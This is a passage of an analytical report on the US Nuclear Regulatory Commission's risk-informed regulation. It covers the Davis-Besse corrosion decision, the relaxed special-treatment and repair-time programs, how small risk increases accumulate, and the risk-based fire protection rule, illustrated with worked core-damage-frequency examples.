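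In February 2003 the NRC's regional office reassessed the danger from the nozzles and concluded that the plant had violated all five principles. It put the frequency of a break at 30 in 1,000 per year, compared with 20 in 1,000 in the 2001 estimate. Multiplying the new figure by the same 2.7 in 1,000 gives an added core damage frequency of 81 in a million per year. The 2001 estimate was therefore reasonably close for the one danger it covered. Meserve pointed out that the cracks were also within the range the staff had predicted.

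It did not cover the danger that the thin lining would burst. When GAO reported in 2004, the NRC still had no estimate of that risk, and the engineering evidence conflicted. Calculations by Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that the damaged head could have held twice the reactor's operating pressure and would have needed at least another year of corrosion to burst. The laboratory then tested a spare head with a similar cavity cut into it. One test ended in a rupture at 2,700 pounds per square inch and another at 2,000, below the operating pressure of 2,185.

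Even a small chance of a burst would have added more risk than the nozzles. A hypothetical 1 in 100 chance over the seven weeks would have added 27 in a million to the chance of core damage, about four times the NRC's unrounded estimate. That assumes emergency cooling would have worked as well as the models predicted. Public Citizen drew attention to a 2003 NRC inspection that found serious defects in the plant's emergency cooling system, so the estimated 2.7 in 1,000 chance of core damage after a burst may also have been too low.

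A later NRC analysis was somewhat more reassuring. According to Resilience's *$600M Damage to Ohio Nuclear Reactor*, the NRC estimated that the head damage posed about the same risk as two other events of the previous decade, a loss of reactor coolant during maintenance at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas and a loss of outside power at the Catawba plant in South Carolina. The NRC also concluded that the containment and other safety systems would have protected the public even if the fuel had been damaged.

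### Whether risk estimates were to blame

Risk estimates helped cause the delay. Some officials told GAO that they accepted the February date largely because of the NRC's risk estimate, and the consultants concluded that it played an important role. But another official ignored it, and Sheron described it as a "calibration point" that mattered only if it was wildly extreme. Specialists in metal fracture gave more weight to how much strength a cracked nozzle retained, which is a traditional engineering consideration.

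Deterministic analysis had recently failed in a similar way at Indian Point 2, the plant that Riccio and McGaffigan argued over in June 2000. A steam generator tube had ruptured there that February, after the inspection was postponed, and forced the reactor to shut down. McGaffigan contrasted it with the Farley plant in Alabama, where Riccio had criticized a probabilistic analysis. "Deterministic analysis is not infallible," he said, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript. Riccio answered that it still seemed more conservative than the new approach. Two cases are too few to show which method errs more often.

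The other explanation, that the guide was sound and the NRC did not follow it, fits the decision better. If the NRC had applied the guide literally, it would have issued the order. In September, the NRC's own staff judged that the plant failed four of the five principles. The plant's estimated risk exceeded the published limit, and the NRC largely disregarded the guide's instructions to examine uncertainty and document the reasoning.

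But the guide itself had weaknesses. The NRC had written it for changes to a plant's license, and a former senior official told GAO that Davis-Besse was really the first time the agency had applied the process to an operational decision. The guide did not rank the five principles or specify what to do when a plant failed some of them. It also left room for the dispute over whether to count risk per year or over the whole delay. These gaps gave officials enough discretion to describe almost any outcome as risk-informed.

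Following the guide would also have shortened the public's exposure to the danger by only seven weeks. The cavity had probably been growing for years, and the NRC observed that a shutdown on 31 December would have uncovered the same corrosion.

Most of the failure came before the seven-week delay. For more than a decade FirstEnergy had put off modifications that would have made the reactor head easier to inspect, mainly because of their cost. The NRC rated the company a good performer and so inspected it less. In 2000, when the agency adopted an inspection program focused on the most risk-significant matters, it dropped its procedure for checking corrosion programs, which inspectors had rarely used because they had higher priorities. That year a plant engineer showed the resident NRC inspector a photograph of rust-colored streaks on the head, but the inspector did not recognize what they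 meant. These events support the watchdogs' argument better than the delay does, because ranking problems by importance left little attention for one that the agency had ranked too low. But the agency ranked it low mostly because of mistaken engineering beliefs about boric acid, which a deterministic regulator could also have held.

### The requirements that followed

The NRC responded by requiring owners of operating pressurized-water reactors to examine their vessel heads more thoroughly than the old rules had demanded. The agency also trained inspectors to recognize boric acid damage and told them to review plants' problem reports more closely. GAO estimated that the changes would take at least 200 extra hours of inspection per reactor each year. The training and closer reviews added oversight but set no new safety standard for the plants.

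The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor, not a risk estimate, prompted all of this. Other countries had acted sooner. France had required extensive preventive examinations of nozzles, which led plant owners to replace vessel heads. Japan had replaced the heads it considered most susceptible before finding any cracks in them.

The NRC was less willing to change how it made decisions. It rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, saying its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations. It also turned down a proposal from its own task force to study how companies weigh costs when deciding on inspections and repairs.

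The detection of small leaks was still an unresolved issue when GAO reported. The NRC's limit on coolant leaks from unidentified sources was one gallon a minute, and FirstEnergy calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked at about one-fortieth of that rate. NRC staff recognized in 1993 that plants would be prudent to consider better ways of detecting small leaks, but the agency had not required them and in March 2004 was still studying whether to do so.

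## Relief from quality, testing and repair-time requirements

Most risk-informed relief is permanent and attracts less notice than the Davis-Besse decision, which concerned one plant for seven weeks. To obtain it, a licensee asks the NRC to amend its license and submits a supporting risk analysis. By 30 September 2025 the agency had approved lighter quality requirements for 67 reactors and flexible repair times for 65, according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2025). Each program now covers most of the country's roughly 94 operating reactors. The programs relax far more requirements than they add, as the watchdogs predicted. They also spread slowly, as the industry complains, although licensees caused much of the delay.

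### Special treatment and the four categories

Under the older rules, equipment is safety-related if a plant needs it to cope with the accidents regulators chose to plan for. The NRC requires "special treatment" for this equipment, meaning tests, documents, staff qualifications and independent checks beyond normal industrial practice. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), regulators often developed these requirements because routine operation and realistic tests could not show that a part would work in an accident.

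That 2004 document created 10 CFR 50.69, an optional rule under which a licensee sorts its equipment a second time, by how important each item is in the risk analysis and in the judgment of an expert panel.

| | High importance in the new analysis | Low importance in the new analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | Keeps special treatment | Loses most special treatment ("moves down") |
| Not safety-related | Gets extra attention ("moves up") | Stays under ordinary industrial practice |

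Under §50.69, a part moved to a lower safety category must still be able to do its job, and the licensee cannot use the rule to remove it from the plant. But the rule deliberately lowers how sure the licensee must be that the part will work, from the traditional standard of "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable confidence". The NRC wrote in its *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69* that the rule preserves the part's function, "albeit at a reduced level of assurance". In *Applying 10 CFR50.69 to Nuclear Procurement*, Wysor and Lee (2019) of Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle plant in Georgia, told other buyers of nuclear parts that the rule would bring no real benefit if the two standards meant about the same thing.

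*Comparison and Examples of Risk-informed Safety Classification in Different Countries* (Helander, 2024) gives the usual thresholds for classifying parts by importance. A part is important if its failures contribute to more than 0.5 percent of the core damage frequency, or if that frequency would more than double with the part out of action. In the earlier example, the generator chain had a frequency of 27 in a million. If the plant's other chains add up to 50 in a million, the generator chain is 35 percent of the total, far above the 0.5 percent threshold, so the generators keep their special treatment.

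The rule requires a risk model only for failures that start inside the plant at full power. Licensees can use simpler methods for fires and earthquakes. Many parts are not in the model, so a panel of engineers sorts them by judgment alone. The panel mostly uses its discretion to be more cautious. At South Texas, the first plant to try this approach, the engineers who reviewed the model's rankings could raise a part's ranking but not lower it.

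### What moved down and what moved up

The South Texas plant won a lighter quality assurance program in November 1997, but earthquake, environmental and engineering-code requirements limited the benefit. In July 1999 it asked for a much wider exemption, which included relief from 15 of the 18 quality assurance criteria for parts of low importance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC approved the exemption in August 2001. In a letter published by the NRC, the agency's outside advisers found the application adequate but warned that it might not be a good template for other plants.

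The South Texas Project had sorted 66,058 components by March 2004, according to its *Exemption from Certain Special Treatment Requirements* (2004). The table compares the plant's results with Helander's figures for three systems at a later, unnamed American plant with several boiling-water reactors.

| Plant and systems | Parts that moved down | Share of safety-related parts | Parts that moved up | Share of other parts |
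|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Texas, 68 systems | 13,755 | 78% | 456 | 0.9% |
| Later plant, residual heat removal | 1,405 | 46% | 27 | 2% |
| Later plant, main steam | 948 | 54% | 294 | 10% |
| Later plant, ventilation | 1,398 | 99.6% | 1 | 0.04% |

At South Texas, 30 parts moved down for each one that moved up. At the later plant, the ratio was about 12 to 1 across the three systems combined.

Even these ratios understate the difference, because moving a part down had larger effects than moving one up. South Texas ended required leak tests at 35 of the points where pipes pass through the containment wall. It could take 251 valves and 8 pumps out of its regulatory testing program, and it began installing ordinary industrial parts. It put all 456 parts that moved up under closer monitoring, but its engineers found no performance problems that called for anything more. The plant's own auditors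 wanted stronger written justification for leaving the existing treatment of those parts unchanged.

None of this shows that the plant became more dangerous. Closer attention to a few hundred important parts could be worth more than thousands of requirements on parts that hardly matter. But licensees choose which systems to sort. The eCFR text of the rule makes them sort a whole system at a time, which prevents some of the "cherry picking" that Travers warned about in 1998. A licensee that cared only about savings would still start with ventilation, where only one part moved up, and might never get to main steam, where 294 did. A newer method from EPRI, the industry's research institute, would reduce this problem by identifying at the start all the parts that should move up.

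Finland uses similar analysis mainly to raise requirements. Its regulator requires plants to check each part's safety class against the risk model. Helander explains that a high risk estimate can raise the class, but a low one generally does not reduce it. At a Finnish plant still at the construction-license stage, the analysis rated several systems in the lower safety classes as highly important, including residual heat removal and the station blackout generators. Upgrading a part is much cheaper before anyone has bought it, so the comparison is a little unfair to the NRC. Still, it shows that the American results tend to lower requirements partly because of how the rule uses PRA, not because of PRA itself.

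The categories depend on the accuracy of the plant's risk model. At South Texas, most changes in a part's category came from revisions to the model, and none came from worsening performance. Lochbaum had pointed out in 2000 how much such models could differ. The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas and the Callaway plant in Missouri share a design, but their estimates of how likely some events were to damage the fuel differed by a factor of 10 to 20. The owner of Watts Bar in Tennessee first calculated that the plant was 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant, Sequoyah, and later revised this to twice as likely. Licensees must now have their models peer reviewed, which should catch some errors of this kind. But differences that large could put a valve in a lower category at one plant while the same valve keeps its special treatment at another plant of the same design.

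South Texas told the NRC in 2004 that it had seen no increase in failures among parts that had moved to a lower category. This is weak evidence, because the plant had begun using the exemption only in January 2002, its reactors were in extended shutdowns for much of the time after that, and it was still doing many of the old tests. The exemption also changed how the plant recorded failures. If a part that had left the testing program failed a test, the plant would write an internal report but would no longer log a failed regulatory test. Radiation monitors and emergency lighting had contributed significantly to the plant's count of equipment failures under the maintenance rule, and the plant removed them from that part of the rule.

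Nobody had a good estimate beforehand of how relaxing the requirements would affect reliability. In the transcript of the NRC's *Meeting of the Joint Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1999), George Apostolakis, who chaired the reliability subcommittee, said that "nobody can quantify the impact of QA requirements on failure rates". South Texas later argued, in its own favor, that no objective evidence showed that less special treatment made parts less reliable. This lack of evidence is a fair objection to claims that the exemption raised risk, but equally to claims that any increase is known to be small.

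### Who caused the delays

The dates support the industry's complaint about slowness, at least at first sight.

| | Special treatment | Flexible repair times |
|---|---|---|
| First plant approved | South Texas, August 2001 | South Texas, July 2007 |
| General rule or template published | November 2004 | March 2012 |
| Vogtle approved | December 2014 | August 2017 |
| Reactors approved by 30 September 2025 | 67 | 65 |
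| Reactors under review on that date | 6 | 6 |

Ten years passed between the special treatment rule and the Vogtle approval, and for most of that time Southern Nuclear had not yet applied. The NRC's *Operating Reactors Sub-Arena*, a running record of its risk-informed work, dates the company's letter of intent to December 2010 and its application to August 2012. The NRC waived the fee and took a little over two years to decide. Southern Nuclear then took until March 2018 to sort seven systems, and Wysor and Lee reported that the team putting the results into practice would start work in April 2019. The NRC received no new applications in fiscal year 2016.

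Interest in 10 CFR 50.69 grew only when the industry coordinated applications. NEI's *Industrywide Coordinated Licensing of 10 CFR 50.69* called for every site to apply, using a standard template. The NRC received seven applications in fiscal year 2017, when it told the industry that it had the staff to review ten a year. That limit would have slowed a fleetwide program, but it cannot explain the low interest during the previous decade.

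The NRC was more responsible for the delay over repair times. It published a template for applications in 2012 and later suspended it, citing difficulty reviewing requests against it. It approved the Vogtle pilot a year after NEI complained in 2016 about slow reviews. In November 2018 the agency approved a new template, which it described as "less complex but more restrictive" than Vogtle's program. Applications moved faster after that. In fiscal year 2025 the NRC completed 99 percent of its safety evaluations for operating reactors on schedules it sets itself.

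### What the relief is worth

Savings on individual parts can be large. Wysor and Lee described a chilled-water pump that cost about $200,000 and took 38 weeks to arrive as a safety-related item. The commercial version cost about $40,000, took 12 to 19 weeks to arrive, and required about 20 hours of engineering work. The price of a one-inch vent valve fell from about $23,000 to $1,918.

Kee and Johnson estimated that maintaining a risk model costs $1 million a year. To cover that through cheaper parts alone, a site would need to replace about six such pumps or nearly 50 of the valves each year, which few sites would do. But the same model can support other programs, and a large piping job can save much more. One EPRI member estimated savings of $5.7 million on two service-water pipes, and $50 million to $100 million on relining 6,500 feet of pipe 11 feet across.

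Other obstacles came from outside the NRC. South Texas had to use up its stock of safety-related parts before it could save on new ones. Some vendors refused to sell it commercial parts or charged the safety-related price for them. Wysor and Lee listed "hidden costs" and cultural resistance among their lessons. Slow regulation is therefore only part of the reason a rule that the industry wanted took so long to pay off.

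### Testing less often and taking longer to repair

The most widespread of these programs lets a licensee set how often it tests each piece of safety equipment, using its risk model, test history and an expert panel. The plant's license used to specify these intervals, but the licensee now moves them into a document it controls. According to the NRC's record for fiscal year 2022, the agency had recently approved the program for the last plant without it. Each approval covers a method for choosing intervals, so the number of approvals does not show how many tests became less frequent.

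With flexible repair times, a plant uses its current condition to calculate how long a repair may take, up to 30 days, instead of following a fixed limit in its license.

The generator example shows what the calculation involves. If each generator fails to start one time in 50, then with one under repair, the frequency of the blackout accident is:

0.03 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.00018 a year, or 180 in a million.

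That is 153 in a million per year more than usual. Three days at this level add about 1.3 in a million to the chance of core damage, and 30 days would add about 12.6 in a million. If workers are also repairing the grid connection, which makes a loss of outside power three times as likely, the plant would reach the same 1.3 in a million in less than a day. A calculated repair time accounts for this, unlike a fixed three-day limit, so it can be shorter than the old limit as well as longer. In this respect the program improves on a fixed rule, provided the model is right.

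The third program reduces the number of pipe weld inspections and concentrates them where the risk analysis suggests that a failure is more likely or would have worse consequences. At the 1999 meeting, Apostolakis described "universal agreement" that this improved on the old approach.

The NRC's tallies for all three programs show how many approvals it gave, but not how much risk it accepted. If flexible repair times had added 1 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage at each of the 65 approved reactors, they would cause roughly one extra core-damaging accident every 15,000 years across those reactors. If they had added 10 in a million, the top of the range that the NRC normally considers, they would cause roughly one every 1,500 years. Neither rate is alarming, but they differ enough that the NRC ought to be able to say which is closer to the truth.

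### How small increases add up

Suppose a licensee makes ten separate requests, each raising core damage frequency by 0.9 in a million. Each request falls in the lowest of the NRC's bands, but together they add 9 in a million, which would fall in the middle band if it were a single request. Two more such requests would bring the total to 10.8 in a million, above the upper limit.

The 1998 guide tells reviewers to consider earlier changes, but the agency relies mainly on each plant's own model to keep track of them. Licensees using 10 CFR 50.69 must review their categories at least every second refueling shutdown to account for changes to the plant.

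An up-to-date model is particularly useful when two changes affect the same chain. In the example, less frequent generator tests raise the frequency of the chain from 27 to 36 in a million. Suppose a second change slows workers down, raising the probability that they fail to restore power in time from 0.3 to 0.4. Alone, this change also adds 9 in a million. With both changes, the frequency is 0.03 × 0.004 × 0.4, or 48 in a million, an increase of 21 instead of 18. A licensee whose model already included the first change would find that the second added 12 in a million, and the NRC would normally reject the request, but a licensee with an old model would report 9, and the request could go ahead.

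Updating is much less effective against a long series of very small changes to unrelated chains. Each change still adds about 0.9 in a million and becomes part of the starting point for the next. If the plant also buys a better pump, or its analysts find that they overestimated some other danger, the total may fall even as the relaxations accumulate. Changes to test intervals are even harder for the NRC to track, because licensees no longer need a license amendment for each one.

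The same problem can arise within a single approval. A part can qualify for lighter treatment if it contributes to less than 0.5 percent of core damage frequency, but 100 parts just below that threshold could contribute to nearly half of it. If lighter treatment doubled the failure rate of all 100, and no two were in the same chain of failures, core damage frequency would rise by almost 50 percent. To prevent this, the rule requires licensees to show with reasonable confidence that any total increase from lighter treatment is small. This requires them to assume how much failure rates might rise, and Apostolakis said nobody had a figure for that.

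From 2014 a committee of senior NRC managers worked on what the agency calls "risk aggregation". It focused mainly on the total risk from different causes, such as fires and equipment failures, rather than on the combined effect of relaxed requirements. By 2017 the staff had prepared training material on uncertainty, and a group of plant owners was trying out a method from EPRI. A more direct check on accumulated relief would be to run each plant's current model with and without the relaxations and publish the difference.

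### The duty to assess risk before maintenance

The clearest added requirement in this area dates from 1999, when the NRC amended the maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65. Every licensee must now assess and manage the added risk before taking equipment out of service for maintenance. Unlike the relief programs, this is compulsory. It also covers a danger that single-failure rules handle badly, which is that losing two pieces of equipment at once can leave the plant vulnerable even when each is within its permitted repair time.

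The duty to assess risk stayed in force at South Texas even for parts that the 2001 exemption released from the rest of the maintenance rule. This added safeguard is good evidence against Lyman's description of the program as a "single-edged sword", but the rule sets no numerical ceiling on the added risk, and a plant with a poor model will get a poor assessment. The duty also helped make longer repair times possible, because it gave plants practice in the kind of calculation they later used to justify them.

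### The stalled rule on large pipe breaks

Emergency cooling systems must cope with the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. A proposed rule, 10 CFR 50.46a, would let plants treat the largest breaks more leniently because they are so unlikely. In December 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still listed finishing this rule as a goal. In its 2026 rewrite, the NRC proposed fixed thresholds to separate the events that a plant's design must withstand from rarer ones. These thresholds could give the industry some of what it wanted by another route. The tightening that Lyman wanted first has also stalled. The NRC proposed new emergency cooling limits in March 2014, and they were still waiting for the Commission's approval at the end of fiscal year 2016.

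*Risk-Informed Initiating Events and Accident Response* (Lawrence and Kadambi, 2022) makes the engineering case for relief. It calls the assumption of an instant break "unjustifiably conservative", because a pipe normally cracks and leaks before it breaks, and plants would detect the leak through monitoring or find the crack during inspections. This is plausible for most pipes, but the leak at Davis-Besse, which was far below the NRC's limit, went unnoticed. The argument also conflicts somewhat with the weld program. If large breaks are improbable partly because plants inspect their pipes, then inspecting fewer welds weakens the case for ignoring large breaks, unless the analysts have credited only the inspections that remain.

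Some plants have already obtained related relief individually. After a pipe break, loose debris could clog the strainers through which emergency cooling water recirculates. Most pressurized-water plants addressed this problem with deterministic methods, but by fiscal year 2021 six had chosen a fully risk-informed analysis. By then, South Texas and Vogtle had received the amendments and exemptions they needed to close the issue.

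### Whether relief makes plants safer

Uhle (2025) argued on behalf of NEI that this flexibility improves safety as well as saving money. Longer repair times and test intervals avoid unnecessary shutdowns, which put stress on a plant. Purchasing rules that cost less to follow let a plant replace a broken part in days instead of months. Fewer weld inspections mean less radiation for workers, and parts moved to a higher safety category get more attention than before.

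The strongest point is that shutting down a plant carries its own risk. Suppose that shutting down the example plant carried a 1 in a million chance of core damage. Running for one more day to finish repairing a generator would then be safer, because it would add only 0.4 in a million. Running for three more days would not, because it would add 1.2 in a million. Fixed repair times don't account for this difference, whereas a risk model can if it covers shutdowns as well as operation at full power.

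The argument about faster purchasing is weaker, because the parts that qualify matter least to safety. If a part contributes to less than 0.5 percent of core damage frequency, a replacement that never failed would lower that frequency by less than 0.5 percent. Hundreds of small gains add up, as NEI could reply, but so do hundreds of small losses in reliability. The Vogtle pump also took 12 to 19 weeks to arrive, which is shorter than 38 weeks but still much longer than a few days.

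The reduction in radiation dose is a real benefit to workers, but other people would bear the risk of a burst pipe. South Texas moved only 456 parts up, compared with 13,755 down. But the plant also planned to add performance monitoring for 55 valves and 16 pumps that its analysis ranked highest, and it was considering regular tests for chillers, dampers and fans that the old program had left out.

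NEI also claims more than the NRC originally did. At the 1999 meeting, a member of the advisory committee asked whether the public would be safer under the revised rules. Mark Cunningham of the NRC staff answered that people would not be less safe but might not be safer either. He said the aim was to improve the process, and that improving safety was "not one of the goals".

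## Fire protection at existing plants

Fire protection may be the best example of a voluntary risk-informed rule that made plants do more. Since 2004, licensees have been able to replace a fixed fire rule with one based on a risk model of their own plant. Several plants made the switch and added pumps, detectors and cable protection. But many of the plants that switched had never met the fixed rule, so it is hard to say whether the NRC loosened a requirement or finally obtained some compliance with one.

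### The Browns Ferry fire and the 1980 rule

On 22 March 1975 workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks where electric cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the seal and then the cables. The fire burned for almost seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*. Lochbaum (2016) recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that it disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of another. Workers kept the fuel covered by improvising with equipment not meant for emergencies.

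The plant had backup systems, but their cables ran so close to those of the main systems that one fire could destroy both, just as a bad batch of fuel could stop both generators in the earlier example.

In 1980 the NRC adopted Appendix R, a deterministic fire protection rule. Licensees had to assume that a fire destroyed everything in a zone, usually one room, and show that enough equipment would survive elsewhere to shut down and cool the reactor. If the main and backup cables shared a room, the licensee could either keep them 20 feet apart with nothing combustible in between or wrap one set in a fire barrier. The barrier had to be rated for one hour if the room had sprinklers or a similar system, and for three hours if it did not. According to *Fire When NOT Ready* (Gunter, Warren and Lochbaum 2008), a report by three watchdog groups, a plant could rely on "manual actions", such as sending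 workers to open valves by hand after a fire had burned the control cables, only if the NRC had approved them.

### A rule that many plants did not meet

Many licensees wrapped their cables in a fire barrier called Thermo-Lag. In 1992 the NRC declared it inoperable after barriers that should have lasted at least an hour failed in less than 30 minutes. Some plants then wrote manual actions into their procedures, without asking the NRC, instead of replacing the material or separating the cables. An NRC official counted about 100 such actions at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. NEI told the agency in 2002 that these actions were widespread and had been common even before the Thermo-Lag problems. It attributed them to past practice and existing NRC guidance. According to Gunter and colleagues, Commissioner Gregory Jaczko said in July 2008 that he did not think there was "one plant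 right now that is in compliance".

Paul Gunter of the watchdog group Beyond Nuclear told the commissioners in December 2011 that the NRC had ordered 26 reactors in 1998 to protect their cables from fire (NRC, *Briefing on NFPA 805 Fire Protection*, 2011). By his account, the owner of Oyster Creek in New Jersey agreed to fix seven fire zones by the end of 2000, and its successor, Exelon, reported in January 2001 that the work was complete. Two years later, inspectors found one of the zones unprotected. Exelon had substituted manual actions instead. It asked for exemptions in 2009, and the NRC granted them for six of the seven zones in March 2011.

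Alex Marion of NEI defended exemptions at the same meeting. The 1980 rule applied to plants with very different layouts, some already built, and an exemption let a plant meet the rule's purpose by other means. That is a good argument for exemptions that the NRC reviews in advance, but a poor one for Oyster Creek, which by Gunter's account had departed from an order years before it asked permission.

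While violations remained, plants used "compensatory measures", typically patrols to look for fires and stray combustibles. The NRC has said it lets owners delay repairs only when such measures keep the plant safe. The measures depend on workers carrying them out, and at Browns Ferry itself, workers deliberately skipped patrols on multiple occasions and the owner paid a $140,000 fine, according to POGO's *NRC Fines Nuclear Power Plant for Fire Safety Violation*.

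### What the 2004 option requires

The alternative, 10 CFR 50.48(c), took effect on 16 July 2004. It adopts, with some exceptions, the National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 805. A licensee that chooses it must identify what could catch fire in each part of the plant and estimate how a fire would spread, which equipment it would disable, and whether detectors, sprinklers and workers would stop it in time. For each departure from the fixed requirements, the licensee must either change the plant or show that the added risk is acceptably low, according to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Alternate Fire Protection Rule*.

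Suppose that the cables for two sets of cooling pumps run 10 feet apart through a room, with no barrier. With invented figures:

- a fire starts in an electrical cabinet there 0.001 times a year;
- it is big enough to threaten both sets of cables in 0.1 of cases;
- nobody puts it out in time in 0.2 of those;
- workers then fail to start a pump by hand in 0.1 of those.

The product is 2 in a million a year. The licensee might leave the cables where they are if the room still had adequate defense in depth and safety margins. Under the 1980 rule, it would have needed a barrier, more distance or an exemption.

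The new option therefore loosens several requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out in *Fission Stories #98* that cables could even touch if computer modeling supported it. Plants can use manual actions that meet set criteria and make some later changes to their fire programs without prior NRC approval. They may also aim for a stable hot shutdown after a fire instead of cooling the reactor all the way down.

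The risk-informed rule also adds requirements. The analysis must cover fires that start while the reactor is shut down, and it can expose dangers that the fixed rule missed. Joe Giitter, who ran the NRC's risk assessment division, said in 2015 that reviewers had seen plants that conformed to the 1980 rule and still had a significant fire risk, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2015). A licensee that switches must also use risk analysis in all its fire decisions from then on. George Apostolakis, by then a commissioner, observed that the rule was voluntary only until a plant adopted it.

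### Numbers, delays and costs

NEI had expected 10 to 15 plants to volunteer. By March 2009 the owners of 51 reactors had said they would switch, though several later withdrew. By May 2019 the NRC had approved the switch for 43 of the 46 reactors whose owners still planned to make it. The NRC expects no further applications.

Approval was slow even for the pilot plants, Harris and Oconee in South Carolina. Lochbaum (2014) reports in *Fire When NOT Ready* that Harris waited 5.1 years after announcing its intention and Oconee waited 5.8 years. Diablo Canyon in California had been waiting nearly 8.5 years when he wrote. The NRC approved Browns Ferry's plan in October 2015, 40 years after the fire there.

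Licensees underestimated the cost. Progress Energy, which owned Harris, at first expected to spend about $40 million on its four plants, including modifications, but by November 2009 it expected to spend $82 million. FirstEnergy's estimate for the two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania rose from $7 million to $15.4 million, excluding modifications and NRC fees. Dan Pace, the FirstEnergy executive in charge, had once thought $1 million a plant was realistic. He told the commissioners that the money might have been better spent on complying with the fixed rule, because "analytical models do not build margins at nuclear power plants", according to the transcript in NRC's *Briefing on Fire Protection Lessons Learned from Shearon Harris* (2009).

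### What plants changed

Some plants did increase their safety margins. The table lists changes that licensees described in NRC briefings between 2009 and 2014, including those on a Browns Ferry work list that Lochbaum showed the commissioners.

| Plant | Physical changes | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 45 modifications, including a diesel-powered backup supply of water for the reactor coolant pump seals, early-warning detectors in electrical cabinets and stronger cable barriers | Core damage frequency from failures inside the plant, not counting fire, fell 20 percent |
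| D.C. Cook, Michigan | Wiring changes for 10 valves, two carbon dioxide systems switched back to automatic, two short cable runs wrapped | Manual actions fell about tenfold |
| Browns Ferry | 74 design changes, including 26 to protect or reroute cables and a new high-pressure water pump with its own diesel generator | No figure given |

The reduction at Harris is the most persuasive figure because it does not depend on the disputed fire models. It came mainly from the seal water supply, which also helps in accidents that do not involve fire. A rule about distances and barriers would probably never have led anyone to install that supply.

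Cook's managers, by contrast, relied more on analysis than on construction, running more than 900 fire scenarios. In one area, power supplies stood so close together that a single fire seemed likely to destroy both circuits. Detailed modeling indicated that it would not, so the plant avoided a "very significant modification". According to the NRC transcript, most of the manual actions that Cook eliminated disappeared because the plant now had to reach only hot shutdown. The remaining actions may well be easier to carry out, but much of the tenfold drop in their number came from changing the goal rather than the plant.

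According to figures that Lochbaum presented in 2014, all the planned modifications at Oconee would together reduce risk by 81 in a million per year. Protection against tornadoes, bursting high-energy pipes and failures inside the plant accounted for about 31 in a million, and fire protection presumably accounted for most of the remaining 50 or so. A reduction of 50 in a million would be five times the NRC's threshold for pursuing a new requirement under the backfit rule.

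Oconee also shows how long such benefits could take to arrive. In January 2013 the NRC refused to let Duke Energy, the plant's owner, finish the work two years late, at the end of 2014. The agency objected that the delay would raise core damage frequency by four times the largest increase it could accept even at a very low-risk plant. Under the 1998 guide, that implies an increase of about 40 in a million a year. Six months later the NRC ordered Duke to finish by November 2016, according to the timeline Lochbaum showed the agency. If none of the benefit arrived before then, the delay added roughly 155 in a million to the chance of core damage, more than 20 times the NRC's estimate for the seven weeks at Davis-Besse. The real figure was probably lower, since Duke would have finished some of the work earlier.

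### Whether the models overstated fire risk

The industry's main technical complaint was that the models predicted more damage than had ever occurred at plants. Paula Marino of Southern Nuclear said that if some of the methods were right, there would already have been a number of serious fires and near misses. Pace compared the results to an engineer's calculation that a car had hit a wall at 337 miles an hour.

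Ken Canavan of EPRI explained how this could happen. The NRC and the industry had written the modeling guide together but had not fully tested it before the pilot plants used it. When a problem arose, a growing group of reviewers, consultants and managers negotiated a solution. Someone would ask "but what if", and the group would settle on an input pessimistic enough to satisfy everyone. The model multiplies these inputs together, so their pessimism compounds. In the cable example, if analysts raise the chance of a big fire from 0.1 to 0.5 and the chance that nobody stops it from 0.2 to 0.5, the estimate goes from 2 to 25 in a million. Neither change looks outrageous, but together they could lead the plant to install a barrier.

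The absence of a fire-caused meltdown does not settle the matter, because if fire contributed a meltdown risk of 50 in a million per reactor-year at each of 100 reactors, one would be expected across the fleet only every 200 years. Smaller fires provide more evidence. The NRC has estimated that a typical plant has three or four significant fires in its lifetime, which would make several hundred across the fleet. These are enough to check how often fires start and how quickly workers put them out, but are much less useful for assessing the rare fire that disables both the main and the backup equipment. Marion acknowledged in 2011 that the industry lacked a strong set of fire data and was still collecting it.

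The NRC's outside advisers concluded in 2011 that the methods, with later corrections, were a sound technical basis for the switch, though they saw room for improvement. A method can be sound enough for that purpose and still overstate risk on average. The agency meanwhile burned electrical cabinets to measure how much heat they release, and tested early-warning detectors so that models could give them "more realistic credit", according to the NRC's *Briefing on National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) Standard 805 Fire Protection* (2014). These tests show that the agency took the complaint seriously, but they were aimed at particular inputs. Neither the tests nor the advisers' review established how far total fire risk was overstated, if at all.

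Watchdogs distrusted the same models for other reasons. Gunter told the commissioners in 2009 that European users given the same case had produced risk estimates that differed by several orders of magnitude. If results depend that heavily on the user, some plants may have bought unnecessary protection and others may have gone without protection they needed. Gunter also noted that the models could not cover sabotage. According to Common Dreams (2010), Lochbaum called the approach "smoke and mirrors" and accused the NRC of ignoring critical comments from independent fire scientists to keep to its schedule.

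Pessimistic models usually lead plants to add protection, so they seem poorly suited to deregulation, but they can also direct that protection to the wrong equipment. At the Farley plant in Alabama, the fire model showed that one of three backup water pumps was very important, and Marino said a manager who looked only at that model could do anything to the other two. The plant's model for other accidents, however, depended heavily on all three.

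By mid-September 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute had proposed letting plants reconsider promised fire-protection modifications if more realistic figures showed that they no longer mattered. NRC staff said they would have to consult the agency's lawyers. The proposal is reasonable if the new figures are better, but licensees would have more reason to look for errors that overstated the need for a modification than for errors that understated it.

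### Relaxation or enforcement

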